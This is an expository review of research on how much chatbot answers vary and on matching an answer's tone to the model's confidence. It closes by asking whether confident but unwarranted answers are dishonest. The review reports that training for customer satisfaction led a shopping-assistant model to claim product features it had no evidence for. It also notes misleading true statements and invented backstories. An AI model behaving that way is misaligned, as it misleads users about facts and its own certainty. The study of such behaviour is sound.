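In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured how much answers varied in the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for board games. Without logging in, they sent each question to each service 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which produced 60,000 responses. The first item in a list matters most, because readers are likely to take it as the best answer.

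| Service | Two replies name the same first item | Share of items two lists have in common | Questions whose first item changed at least once in 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 60% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 57% | 81% |

Overall, two replies to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both lists contained both first items, but in a different order. Even when two ChatGPT replies used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists were not identical on average.

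Many of the questions had several good answers, and some were matters of taste, so these figures don't mean that 32% of answers were wrong. Objective questions got more stable lists than subjective ones, but the other features the researchers examined, including topic, language and length, were weak predictors of stability. A user therefore can't easily tell from the question whether another attempt would give a different answer.

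Other recent measurements range from near-perfect stability to very little, partly because they measure different things.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked each model the same 15 questions about bird flu 30 times. They turned every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Average similarity was between .93 and .97, where 1 means identical. These scores look high partly because the researchers rescaled them from a range of −1 to 1, so two unrelated texts would score about .5 instead of 0. Two long replies about whether bird flu spreads through breast milk could also score high despite reaching opposite conclusions, if they shared most of their other content.

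Tasks that leave more to the model's judgement produce far more variation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models repeatedly find the main themes in a collection of customer comments. The share of themes that changed between runs was 62% for Claude Fable 5, 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With Fable 5, the share rose from 55% for 100 comments to 73% for 5,000. A manager who read only one report would have no sign that the next might list mostly different themes.

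A model's answers can also vary on problems with a single right answer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), models attempted 25 solvable engineering problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time, so on eight problems a user who saw only one run could have seen either a success or a failure.

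A total score can hide this instability. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' exam scores varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs. But a model can get different questions wrong each time and still earn the same score, so someone who asks only one question can't assume from a stable score that they would get the same answer again.

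### When agreement fails to show accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between replies can expose fabrications. They had GPT-4o mini answer 200 questions five times each, and a second program checked every pair of replies for contradictions. Each question's score was the share of its ten pairs that conflicted. If one reply contradicted the other four, and those four agreed with each other, the score was 0.4.

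The score separated fabricated answers from sound ones with an AUC of .60, modestly better than chance. On 50 questions about recent events its AUC was .92, but only three of those answers counted as fabricated, so each one determined a third of the result. GPT-4o judged which answers were fabricated, and it had no reference answers for recent events, so it may have missed some. The researchers call the .92 suggestive, not definitive. The other half of their method, counting web sources that supported the answers, did no better than chance overall (.47).

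On the other 150 questions, the score's AUC was .59. These came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably explains much of the weak result. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data may repeat it in all five replies, leaving no contradictions to find.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took questions that a model had got wrong, sampled 15 more replies to each, and called the error "self-consistent" if all of them gave the same wrong answer. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish right answers from these errors and from errors that varied.

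| Method | AUC, errors that varied | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | .82–.92 | .36–.54 |
| pTrue | .67–.85 | .53–.75 |

The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions. Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because it is zero when every reply agrees and no right answer can score lower. Some right answers vary a little, so they look less reliable than the repeated errors, which is how an AUC can fall below .5.

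This limit may matter more as models improve. Among nine models of different sizes, Tan and colleagues found that larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions in 100 wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time on 10 of them. Resampling could expose up to 30 of the 40 errors. If a newer model gets only 15 wrong but still repeats 10, resampling could expose at most five, and most of its errors would look as stable as its right answers.

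A different model is a better check than a second reply from the same one. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also improved error detection by training a program on how a second model processed the answers.

### What readers make of several answers

Showing people several replies should correct the false impression that one reply gives, as long as they read them and draw the right conclusion. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people in the United States and Britain. Participants said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had edited ChatGPT's text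 so that right and wrong passages had nearly the same supporting details.

People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's abilities slightly lower, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjusting for other factors. Conflict had a clearer effect on whether people gave up their own answer. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when they saw one passage or several that all agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer.

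People relied on the model less, but they were no better at judging when to rely on it. They followed the majority answer in 71% of cases when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Others chose whichever passage seemed more logical or fluent, so when the passages conflicted, they fell back on the same cues that make a single answer misleading.

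The paper also reports that conflicting passages improved comprehension, measured with three questions about the text. But average scores were similar with and without conflict. The improvement appears only in a regression that adjusts for other factors, and only for people who saw two passages. Two conflicting passages always meant one right and one wrong, so the statistics can't separate the effect of noticing a conflict from the effect of getting one right passage instead of two or none.

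Lee and colleagues also used their data to simulate assistants with different levels of accuracy. Reading two passages improved comprehension at every level, and improved it more as accuracy rose, whereas reading three reduced it. But if an assistant is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two passages conflict on only about 4% of questions (2 × .98 × .02). Conflict is therefore very unlikely to explain the growing benefit, which may come from reading the same facts twice.

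In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 people at a university one question each, with one reply from GPT-4, ten replies at once, or ten replies with similar passages marked in colour. The number of replies had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could have missed all but large effects.

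In interviews, several participants took matching answers as proof that the answer was right. One said that after getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google." When the answers differed, one person decided that the system had "no idea what it's talking about", but another thought the variety showed how much it knew.

One of the questions, a puzzle about three women, shows how majority voting can fail. Eight of the ten replies the paper prints begin by saying that one of the women, Keira, has an elder brother, even though she is the oldest child in her family. Only two begin with the right woman, Clarissa. A reader who counted votes would be more confident of the wrong answer after ten replies than after one.

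### Reading cost and better judgement

Ten 100-word replies add up to 1,000 words, most of them repetition. Swoopes and colleagues gave people two minutes for one reply and four minutes for ten. Participants didn't report a heavier workload with ten replies, and the researchers suspect some hadn't read them thoroughly. Lee and colleagues suggest that skimming may also explain why three passages did worse than two.

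Reif and colleagues found the same problem among specialists. The 13 researchers they interviewed often sampled five to ten outputs to see how a model behaved, but found the blocks of text overwhelming. The team built a tool that merges many outputs into a branching diagram, with shared phrases in the middle and differences on separate paths. They then tested the diagram against a plain list in three experiments with other participants, who imagined they were designing a fantasy game.

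People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram than with the list when judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied. The list was better for finding specific details, by about 6 points, and for finding differences, by about 10. In the experiment on details, which used 20 outputs at a time, 18 of 44 participants ran out of time with one of the two displays. A summary seems to work for showing how much outputs vary, but people still have to read the text to see how they differ. The outputs described monsters and places, so the experiments don't show whether either display would help people judge facts.

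Software could do most of the reading instead. Lee and colleagues suggest highlighting the differences between replies, or showing what percentage of them share an answer. A chatbot could also show a second reply only when it conflicts with the first. For an accurate model, this would add text to few answers. But the checks take time, and Zhang and colleagues' full procedure, which included web searches, took 17 to 26 seconds per question, too slow for ordinary conversation.

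These displays would help readers more when replies disagree than when they agree. If two replies to a factual question give different years, at least one must be wrong, so the reader has a good reason to look the year up. Replies that give the same year may still be wrong, and "10 out of 10 replies agree" could make a repeated error more convincing than a single reply would. Showing an answer from another company's model might reduce that risk, since different models seldom repeat the same error, but none of these experiments with readers tested this.

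## Making the style of an answer match the model's confidence

A developer can use the model's confidence to decide how sure a single reply sounds, instead of showing readers several replies. If answers sounded sure only when the model's confidence was high, tone would be a useful guide for readers who judge by it. Researchers have tried to do this with rules, prompts and training, but have tested only some of these methods on people.

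### Choosing the wording by rule

Steyvers and colleagues tried the simplest method. In their experiment on explanation length, how sure an explanation sounded had no connection with the model's confidence. Their rule would instead choose among the three wordings, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", by comparing the model's confidence p with two thresholds:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

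For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were .65 and .75, so an answer with a model confidence of .50 would get the first wording, one with .70 the second, and one with .90 the third.

No participant used an assistant that followed this rule. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the existing estimates for which the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

| Model | Readers' ECE, default | Readers' ECE, rule | Readers' AUC, default | Readers' AUC, rule | Model's AUC |
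|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .264 | .150 | .589 | .694 | .751 |
| PaLM 2 | .291 | .225 | .602 | .652 | .746 |
| GPT-4o mini | .165 | .111 | .592 | .689 | .781 |

The rule closed about a third to two thirds of the discrimination gap. It also narrowed the calibration gap, and on trivia the readers' estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence (an expected calibration error of .111, compared with .141).

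The table overstates how well the rule works, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for readers of GPT-3.5's explanations was .649 and the ECE was .203, both still better than with default explanations. But the simulation may understate what a real system could do. Participants saw both confident and unsure wording on right and wrong answers alike, so they had no reason to learn to trust the wording, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants learned to follow Marvin's wording when it was accurate.

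Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. An explanation that sounds unsure warns readers that the model's answer may be wrong but doesn't tell them which option is right. A reader who can't choose between the other options still does best to pick the model's answer. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up, which the experiment didn't allow.

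### Faithful uncertainty

To improve on such a rule, researchers need to measure how well a reply's wording matches the model's confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a reply into its separate claims and give each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that someone judging only by the reply would give to the claim being true. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Language models do the scoring. The faithfulness of a reply with n claims is

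$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

where Aᵢ is the i-th claim. In their example, a model states plainly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then gives 1961 as his birth year with the hedges "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose that the first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and no resampled answer contradicts it. Suppose the second has a decisiveness of .5, and 8 of the 20 resampled answers give another year, so its confidence is .6. The faithfulness is 1 − (0 + .1)/2 = .95. Without the hedge, the second claim's decisiveness would be 1 and the score would fall to 1 − (0 + .4)/2 = .80. If all 20 answers had agreed on 1961, the hedged reply would score only .75 and the plain one 1, because the measure also penalises needless doubt.

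A faithful reply can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong year every time, stating that year plainly gets a perfect score for faithfulness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that faithfulness is a more realistic goal than accuracy, because a faithful reply only has to match the model's internal state.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly over ten levels of confidence, so that a model doesn't score well just by being confident most of the time. A model that never hedges scores .5, because the faithfulness of an unhedged claim equals the model's confidence in it, and the confidence levels average .5. With an ordinary prompt, five models from OpenAI and Google never hedged and scored between .52 and .57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to .70,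 for Gemini Ultra, but the hedges matched the model's confidence only weakly.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models on ten sets of questions. The models averaged between .36 and .54 without special instructions, and between .50 and .62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions. The team's method, also called MetaFaith, has one language model write instructions that describe another as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges to use. On questions about obscure people and things, GPT-4o mini's score rose from .57 with a simple request for hedges to .75 with MetaFaith. Instructions that kept the sample hedges but dropped the description of self-awareness reached about .69. Across the four models compared, these instructions achieved between half and roughly three quarters of MetaFaith's gain.

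A model could score .75 without distinguishing doubtful claims from reliable ones. If it stated every claim with a decisiveness of .5 and its confidence levels were evenly spread, the gap between the two would average .25. This would match GPT-4o mini's score with MetaFaith, but readers couldn't use the model's hedges to decide which answers to check. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from more hedging overall rather than better-placed hedging. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help to separate these effects, and it was weak in most models for the simpler prompts.

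In 83% of comparisons, people preferred MetaFaith's replies to those produced by simply asking a model to hedge. That is good evidence that well-written hedges don't put readers off, but it doesn't show whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Calibrating a model's confidence to its accuracy doesn't automatically make its wording reflect that confidence more faithfully. When Liu and colleagues combined the simple prompt with two methods meant to make confidence match accuracy, faithfulness scores fell from .51–.62 to .10–.29, well below the score of a model that never hedges.

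### Learning from a simulated listener

Training can also reward a model directly for how its wording affects a reader. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this with a language model as the reader.

1. A "speaker" model, Mistral-7B, writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The prompt asks for replies that reflect how confident it is.
2. A "listener" model reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out. Its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept the answer only if it sounds confident.
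3. A program checks the speaker's answer against the correct one and ranks the outcomes. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected come first, right answers that it rejected come next, and wrong answers that it accepted come last.
4. Two replies to the same question with different ranks form a preference pair. Training on 13,785 such pairs makes the speaker more likely to write the better reply of each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

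When the right month is December, this ranking places a hesitant "June" above a confident "June", and a confident "December" above a hesitant one. It even places a hesitant wrong answer above a hesitant right answer, because it favours answers whose tone matches their correctness. Training on correctness alone, without a listener, did much less to separate right replies from wrong ones. The simulated listener's judgements distinguished the two with an AUC of .54 for Mistral-7B before either kind of training, .58 after training on correctness, and .74 after LACIE.

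The researchers then showed 100 questions to five people recruited online, with answers from the original model or the trained one. They told the participants that the answers came from a trivia teammate and that they should reject any answer less than 50% likely to be right. The analysis left out questions whose answers the participants already knew.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
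| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. If we treat acceptance as a high estimate and rejection as a low one, their AUC rose from about .54 to .70, similar to the improvement from the selection rule. Their decisions also improved, unlike those of the Irvine participants. In the game, participants gained a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. By that scoring, the total rises from 6 points to 33.5. Participants only had to decide whether to accept an answer, so knowing when to doubt it was enough to improve their decisions.

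The evidence is limited to five judges and one small, old model. The model was instructed to show its confidence, so these weren't strictly default answers. Some of the improvement came from refusals, which are easy to reject. On a larger set of questions, the trained model gave no answer to 25%, compared with about 1% for the original model. The original model had correctly answered about a third of the questions that the trained model declined, so the extra caution removed some correct answers.

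Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied a similar idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged these into one summary that stated how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself. In a second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to forecast the answer to a question, and the training reward was

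$$R=\ln f(y)$$

where f(y) is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer y. This reward discourages overclaiming. Suppose a model's claim on a two-way question is right 60% of the time. If its wording leads the reader to give the claim 60%, the average reward is .6 ln .6 + .4 ln .4 = −.67. If the wording leads the reader to 90%, the average is .6 ln .9 + .4 ln .1 = −.98. No other forecast does better on average than the one that matches the true frequency.

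Both simulated readers and people made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of versions trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate. Although the model had far less factual knowledge than GPT-4, simulated readers' calibration error was similar for the two. However, the paragraphs contain many percentages. Asked for a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren" and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the uncertainty was warranted, but neither option was correct.

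### More hedges or a different style

Most of these methods change what an answer states about its certainty, not its implicit style. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns a phrase to each range of model confidence and trains the model on answers that include the phrase. For the lowest range, below .1, the phrase is "It is impossible". A person would rarely give an answer and then call it impossible, which suggests that phrases for probabilities don't always suit answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite a finished answer with hedges suited to its confidence. The rewriting prompt tells the model to keep the meaning and adjust only the tone.

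Tao and colleagues found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless a prompt or extra training improves them. On questions people had typed into a search engine, their trained model's hedges were a better measure of its confidence than the percentages it stated on request. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a weakness of such training. The examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes, so an example that teaches "I don't know" about a fact the model knows teaches it false doubt. A model may also learn a shortcut that doesn't depend on its own uncertainty, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name.

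Hedges alone may be enough to help readers. In an experiment with 81 people, Steyvers and colleagues gave the model its default explanation and told it to rewrite the text as if it were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. In the example they print, the unsure version begins "I am not entirely sure, but I believe" and otherwise keeps nearly all of the default text. With the selection rule, readers had an AUC of .678 for GPT-3.5 and .689 for PaLM 2, about as good as when the unsure explanations also gave different reasons. Changing the reasons also carries risks. When GPT-3.5 was told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure of a correct answer, it argued against the answer and then endorsed a wrong option.

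An assistant could signal its confidence implicitly through length, giving full reasons when its confidence is high and a bare statement when it is low. Longer explanations raised readers' estimates in the same experiments, but the selection rule ignored length, and nobody seems to have tested this approach. It would also leave readers with little reasoning to check when an answer most needs checking.

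LACIE did change implicit style. When the researchers coded 100 answers without knowing which model had written them, they found that the trained model gave more supporting details, hedged more and gave fewer bare answers. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that people may find this tone annoying. A more serious problem is that the training checked only whether the final answer was right. The original model sometimes invented backstories, such as having seen a film in the cinema, and the training would reward such a story if it made a correct answer sound convincing.

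A model can also convey doubt without a hedge by being vague, as when it isn't sure of a date and gives only the decade. Band and colleagues' trained model made more vague claims in biographies, which helps to explain why more of its claims were true. Yona and colleagues tried an instruction to answer only as precisely as the model's knowledge allowed, and the scores stayed between .51 and .54. But their score can't show the benefit of vagueness. A model can be more confident in a vaguer claim, but the score averages evenly over confidence levels, so any model that states all its claims plainly gets about .5. They also limited their measure to explicit hedges, so it doesn't directly cover tone, detail or length.

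### When reasoning inflates the confidence

All these methods need a good estimate of the model's confidence, and visible or hidden reasoning can make that estimate less accurate. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model answers "3 inches" when the correct answer is 2 inches, whether or not it reasons first. When it does reason, the probability it assigns to "3 inches" rises as the text moves towards that answer, and ends up higher than without reasoning.

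By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has already reached one, so the probability of the answer mostly reflects whether it agrees with the reasoning, not whether it is correct. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the higher confidence, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason without being asked.

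On difficult mathematical and academic questions, reasoning made the models more accurate but made their token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A rule that chose wording based on those probabilities would use "sure" for too many wrong answers. For example, if reasoning raised the confidence in a wrong answer from .60 to .95, the rule for GPT-3.5 would switch from "not sure" to "sure".

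Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable in these tests and often improved with reasoning. Yona, Liu and their colleagues measure confidence by resampling, so this problem affects their methods less, but those methods require many extra answers and still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. The effect may also depend on how a model reports its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites research in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did, and Welch and colleagues had mixed results when they asked models directly whether their answers were right. Their experiments used open models of modest size, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to the largest assistants.

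### Simulated readers and real ones

Training against a simulated reader is inexpensive, but the model learns to produce whatever persuades that reader. LACIE's simulated listener accepted 55% of the trained Mistral-7B's right answers, down from 76% before training, while human judges accepted 81%, down from 84%. The difference was harmless here because people accepted more of the right answers than the listener did. But a listener that gave too much weight to details would train the model to add too many of them.

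Using a model in place of human judges also affects the measurements. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's decisiveness scores with human ratings of hedged answers and found a correlation of .67, so the judge accounted for less than half of the variation in the ratings. The scoring method from Yona and colleagues' earlier study reached only .21 on the same test, although their own check had found broad agreement with people. Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 rated scientific conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, which is another reason not to assume that a model reads as people do.

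Band and colleagues' simulated readers agreed closely with crowdworkers. But both groups were told to ignore what they already knew, and much of the text stated its confidence in percentages. Percentages are easy to interpret, so agreement on them doesn't mean that a model and a person would respond alike to a brisk tone or a long list of reasons.

People also differ in how they interpret the same style. In the Irvine experiment, the average correlation between two participants' ratings of the nine styles was about .55 for the multiple-choice models and .34 for trivia. Tao and colleagues point out that people interpret the same hedge very differently, and suggest representing its meaning as a distribution of probabilities instead of an average. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does this for its word list, but it gets the distributions from a group of language models, not from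 people.

If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, a model can't use the word in a way that is calibrated for both. Band and colleagues therefore define linguistic calibration relative to a particular reader. A model that is calibrated for a typical crowdworker may still mislead a doctor or a teenager.

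## Whether unwarranted implied confidence is dishonest

Developers could make the tone of an answer match the model's confidence more closely than it usually does. Whether it is dishonest not to do so depends partly on whether dishonesty requires a speaker who knows the implied confidence is unwarranted.

In the town bridge example, a user asks when the bridge opened, and the model gives 1887 a probability of .5, 1889 a probability of .3 and 1878 a probability of .2. It replies, without hedging, that the bridge opened on 14 May 1887 and adds a paragraph about the mayor's speech and the brass band. The bridge opened in 1889. The user has no way to see that the model's confidence in 1887 was only 50%.

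| Charge | What it requires | Does the bridge answer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | A deliberate falsehood that the speaker doesn't believe | No, because nothing suggests a purpose |
| Misleading | Leading the listener to a false conclusion (on stricter versions, deliberately) | Yes, unless the charge requires a purpose |
| Bullshit | Indifference to whether a statement is true | The date doesn't, but the tone nearly does |
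| Negligent falsehood | A statement too likely to be false, when an AI system could have recognised this | Probably |

### Lying and misleading

On the usual definition, a liar deliberately says something false that they don't believe. The bridge answer is false, but it is hard to say whether the model believed it. If its probabilities stand in for beliefs, 1887 was its best guess but no more likely to be right than wrong, and the added details make the whole reply even less likely to be right. One user in five would have got 1878 in the same sure tone, although that date was probably wrong by the model's own probabilities. So an answer can meet the disbelief condition by chance, but the falsehood still isn't deliberate.

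*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of lying for machines that requires neither belief nor intention. Under this definition, a false statement is a lie if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The paper suggests testing this by imagining that the facts, or what the speaker had learned, had been different. A lie would change with the speaker's interests but hardly at all with the facts.

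The date doesn't look like a lie on this test, because the model would probably have answered 1889 if the training text had mentioned it more often. The tone looks more like one. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged one, and an assistant trained on such scores might sound just as sure at 30% confidence as at 90%. Evans and colleagues apply the test to statements, not tone, and they don't count every weak case as lying. People with self-serving biases show a mild form of the same pattern.

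The charge of misleading fits better, because it concerns what the answer implies. A reader who follows Grice's reasoning will conclude that the model has adequate evidence for the date, but it doesn't. The answer would mislead even if the bridge had opened in 1887, because the reader would still overestimate the evidence for the date and might trust the next plain answer too much.

A game-show contestant can guess without being dishonest because everyone knows the answer is a guess, but nobody has told an assistant's user that its answer may be one. Almotahari notes that philosophers in Grice's tradition regard deception as parasitic on cooperation. People trust plain statements because human speakers usually mention their doubts. An assistant that seldom hedges gives them no such reason to trust its plain statements.

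However, a misleading answer is dishonest only if someone is responsible for its tone. A stopped clock, for example, misleads people, but we don't call it dishonest.

### ChatGPT as bullshit

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech meant to have an effect on an audience, by a speaker who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applied the idea to language models. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 paper distinguishes "soft" bullshit, indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also means to mislead the audience about their motives. The bridge answer could be soft bullshit, but it isn't hard bullshit unless the model has a motive to hide.

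One objection to the charge of indifference is that only something that can care about truth can be indifferent to it. If so, the charge can only mean that truth plays no part in shaping the output, which is often false. Williams and Bayne describe Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between models trained only to predict text, whose sentences may function merely to be probable, and models trained further for accuracy, whose sentences can have the function of being true. ChatGPT has had this further training. The charge is therefore too sweeping for the date of the bridge, though it is stronger against the tone.

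Bergstrom and Ogbunu hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they avoid the objection by defining a language model's bullshit through its designers' intentions. On their view, we should ask what the developer wanted the confident tone to achieve. Liang and colleagues disagree and treat the system itself as an agent, counting the probability it gives a statement as its "effective belief" and the outcomes its output favours as its "effective intent".

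### Measuring indifference to truth

To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it assigns a high probability. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ₁ is the model's average probability for the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is a correlation between belief and claim.

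Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of .9, .7, .3 and .1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, the correlation r between its probabilities and its claims is .95, and the index is .05. If it instead affirms the statements at .9 and .3 and denies the other two, r falls to .32 and the index rises to .68. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have a low index, but its r would be negative. The index therefore distinguishes lying from bullshit, because a lying model's claims still depend on what it believes.

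The index is of little use for judging the bridge answer, because it needs a whole set of claims and records only whether the model affirmed or denied each one. An affirmation at 50% counts the same as one at 99%. A model that affirmed statements it considered .95 and .55 likely to be true, and denied those it put at .45 and .05, would have a fairly low index of .22, even if it sounded equally sure every time. One could adapt the index by correlating the model's probabilities with how sure its answers sound, which is close to what Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score does.

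The paper's experiment on training is more relevant. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, played a shopping assistant in 1,200 scenarios, each with three versions. In one version the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the assistant's information didn't show whether it had the feature. Liang and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's preferences described earlier. Here the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

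| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Replied that it was unknown, before | Replied that it was unknown, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row is closest to the bridge case. When the assistant had no information, it said so 62% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. One customer asked for a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the Llama 2 model replied that two of the three sets had no panel type listed. After training, it replied that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vivid colours.

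The index rose by about .29. Liang and colleagues found that the model was not much worse at estimating the truth, but was less committed to reporting it. Claims increased most where the model assigned a low probability. More than 80% of replies now got the top satisfaction rating, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement.

The training rewarded pleasing a customer who hadn't yet discovered the truth, so a large effect is unsurprising. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might see a much smaller effect. On two broader tests, the forms of bullshit measured became only about 4 to 10 percentage points more common. In another analysis, GPT-4o had an index of .99, almost the maximum, but this covered only cases where the truth was unfavourable to the product, so the model's probabilities may have varied too little to predict its claims.

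The bridge answer fits well with one of the four forms, "unverified claims", which means asserting things confidently without evidence. In the shopping scenarios, such claims were associated with worse purchases both before and after training. The most harmful form after training was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

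People find these categories hard to apply. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label replies, agreement ranged from .03 to .18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of the people agreed. Some cases are clear, but "bullshit" would be a poor basis for a rule that carries penalties for companies.

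### Negligence instead of intent

Evans and colleagues wanted a standard that outsiders could check. They decided that requiring only honesty, in the sense that a system never states what it doesn't believe, wouldn't be enough. It is hard to establish what a system believes, and training that rewarded both honesty and a convenient falsehood could lead the system to believe the falsehood.

A developer required to match a model's tone to its confidence could likewise comply by making the model more confident. If further training raised the model's probability for 1887 from .5 to .95, a plain answer of 1887 would match its confidence but still be wrong.

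They therefore propose judging whether a statement is a negligent falsehood, regardless of why it was made.

1. Evaluators work out what the statement claims and how confidently.
2. They score its accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything now known, including evidence found later.
3. A group of benchmark models, trained to approximate the evaluators' scores, also scores it. This shows whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time.
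4. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is negligent.

Suppose the threshold for a plainly stated date is .8. The evaluators find the town's records and score the bridge answer close to 0, and the benchmark models score it at about .5, so it is negligent. If hundreds of websites had copied the wrong date from one another and the benchmark models had scored the answer at .9, it would pass, although the user would be just as wrong.

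This standard takes tone into account. Evans and colleagues write that a statement more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its wording "suggested much more confidence than it deserved". The bridge answer is 50% likely to be true, which is lower than in that example. Given the same evidence, "I think it was 1887, but I'm not sure" could be acceptable because it claims less.

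The threshold would vary with the subject and rise as technology improved. It wouldn't depend on the particular system, so a company couldn't excuse careless answers by deploying a weak one. Evans and colleagues also consider comparing a statement with what other assistants would reply, but if every developer trains on similar preferences, every assistant will sound equally sure and each will look normal beside the rest. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

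A negligent answer can still be a minor offence. To score whole systems, they suggest weighting each false claim by

$$(1-\text{accuracy})^a$$

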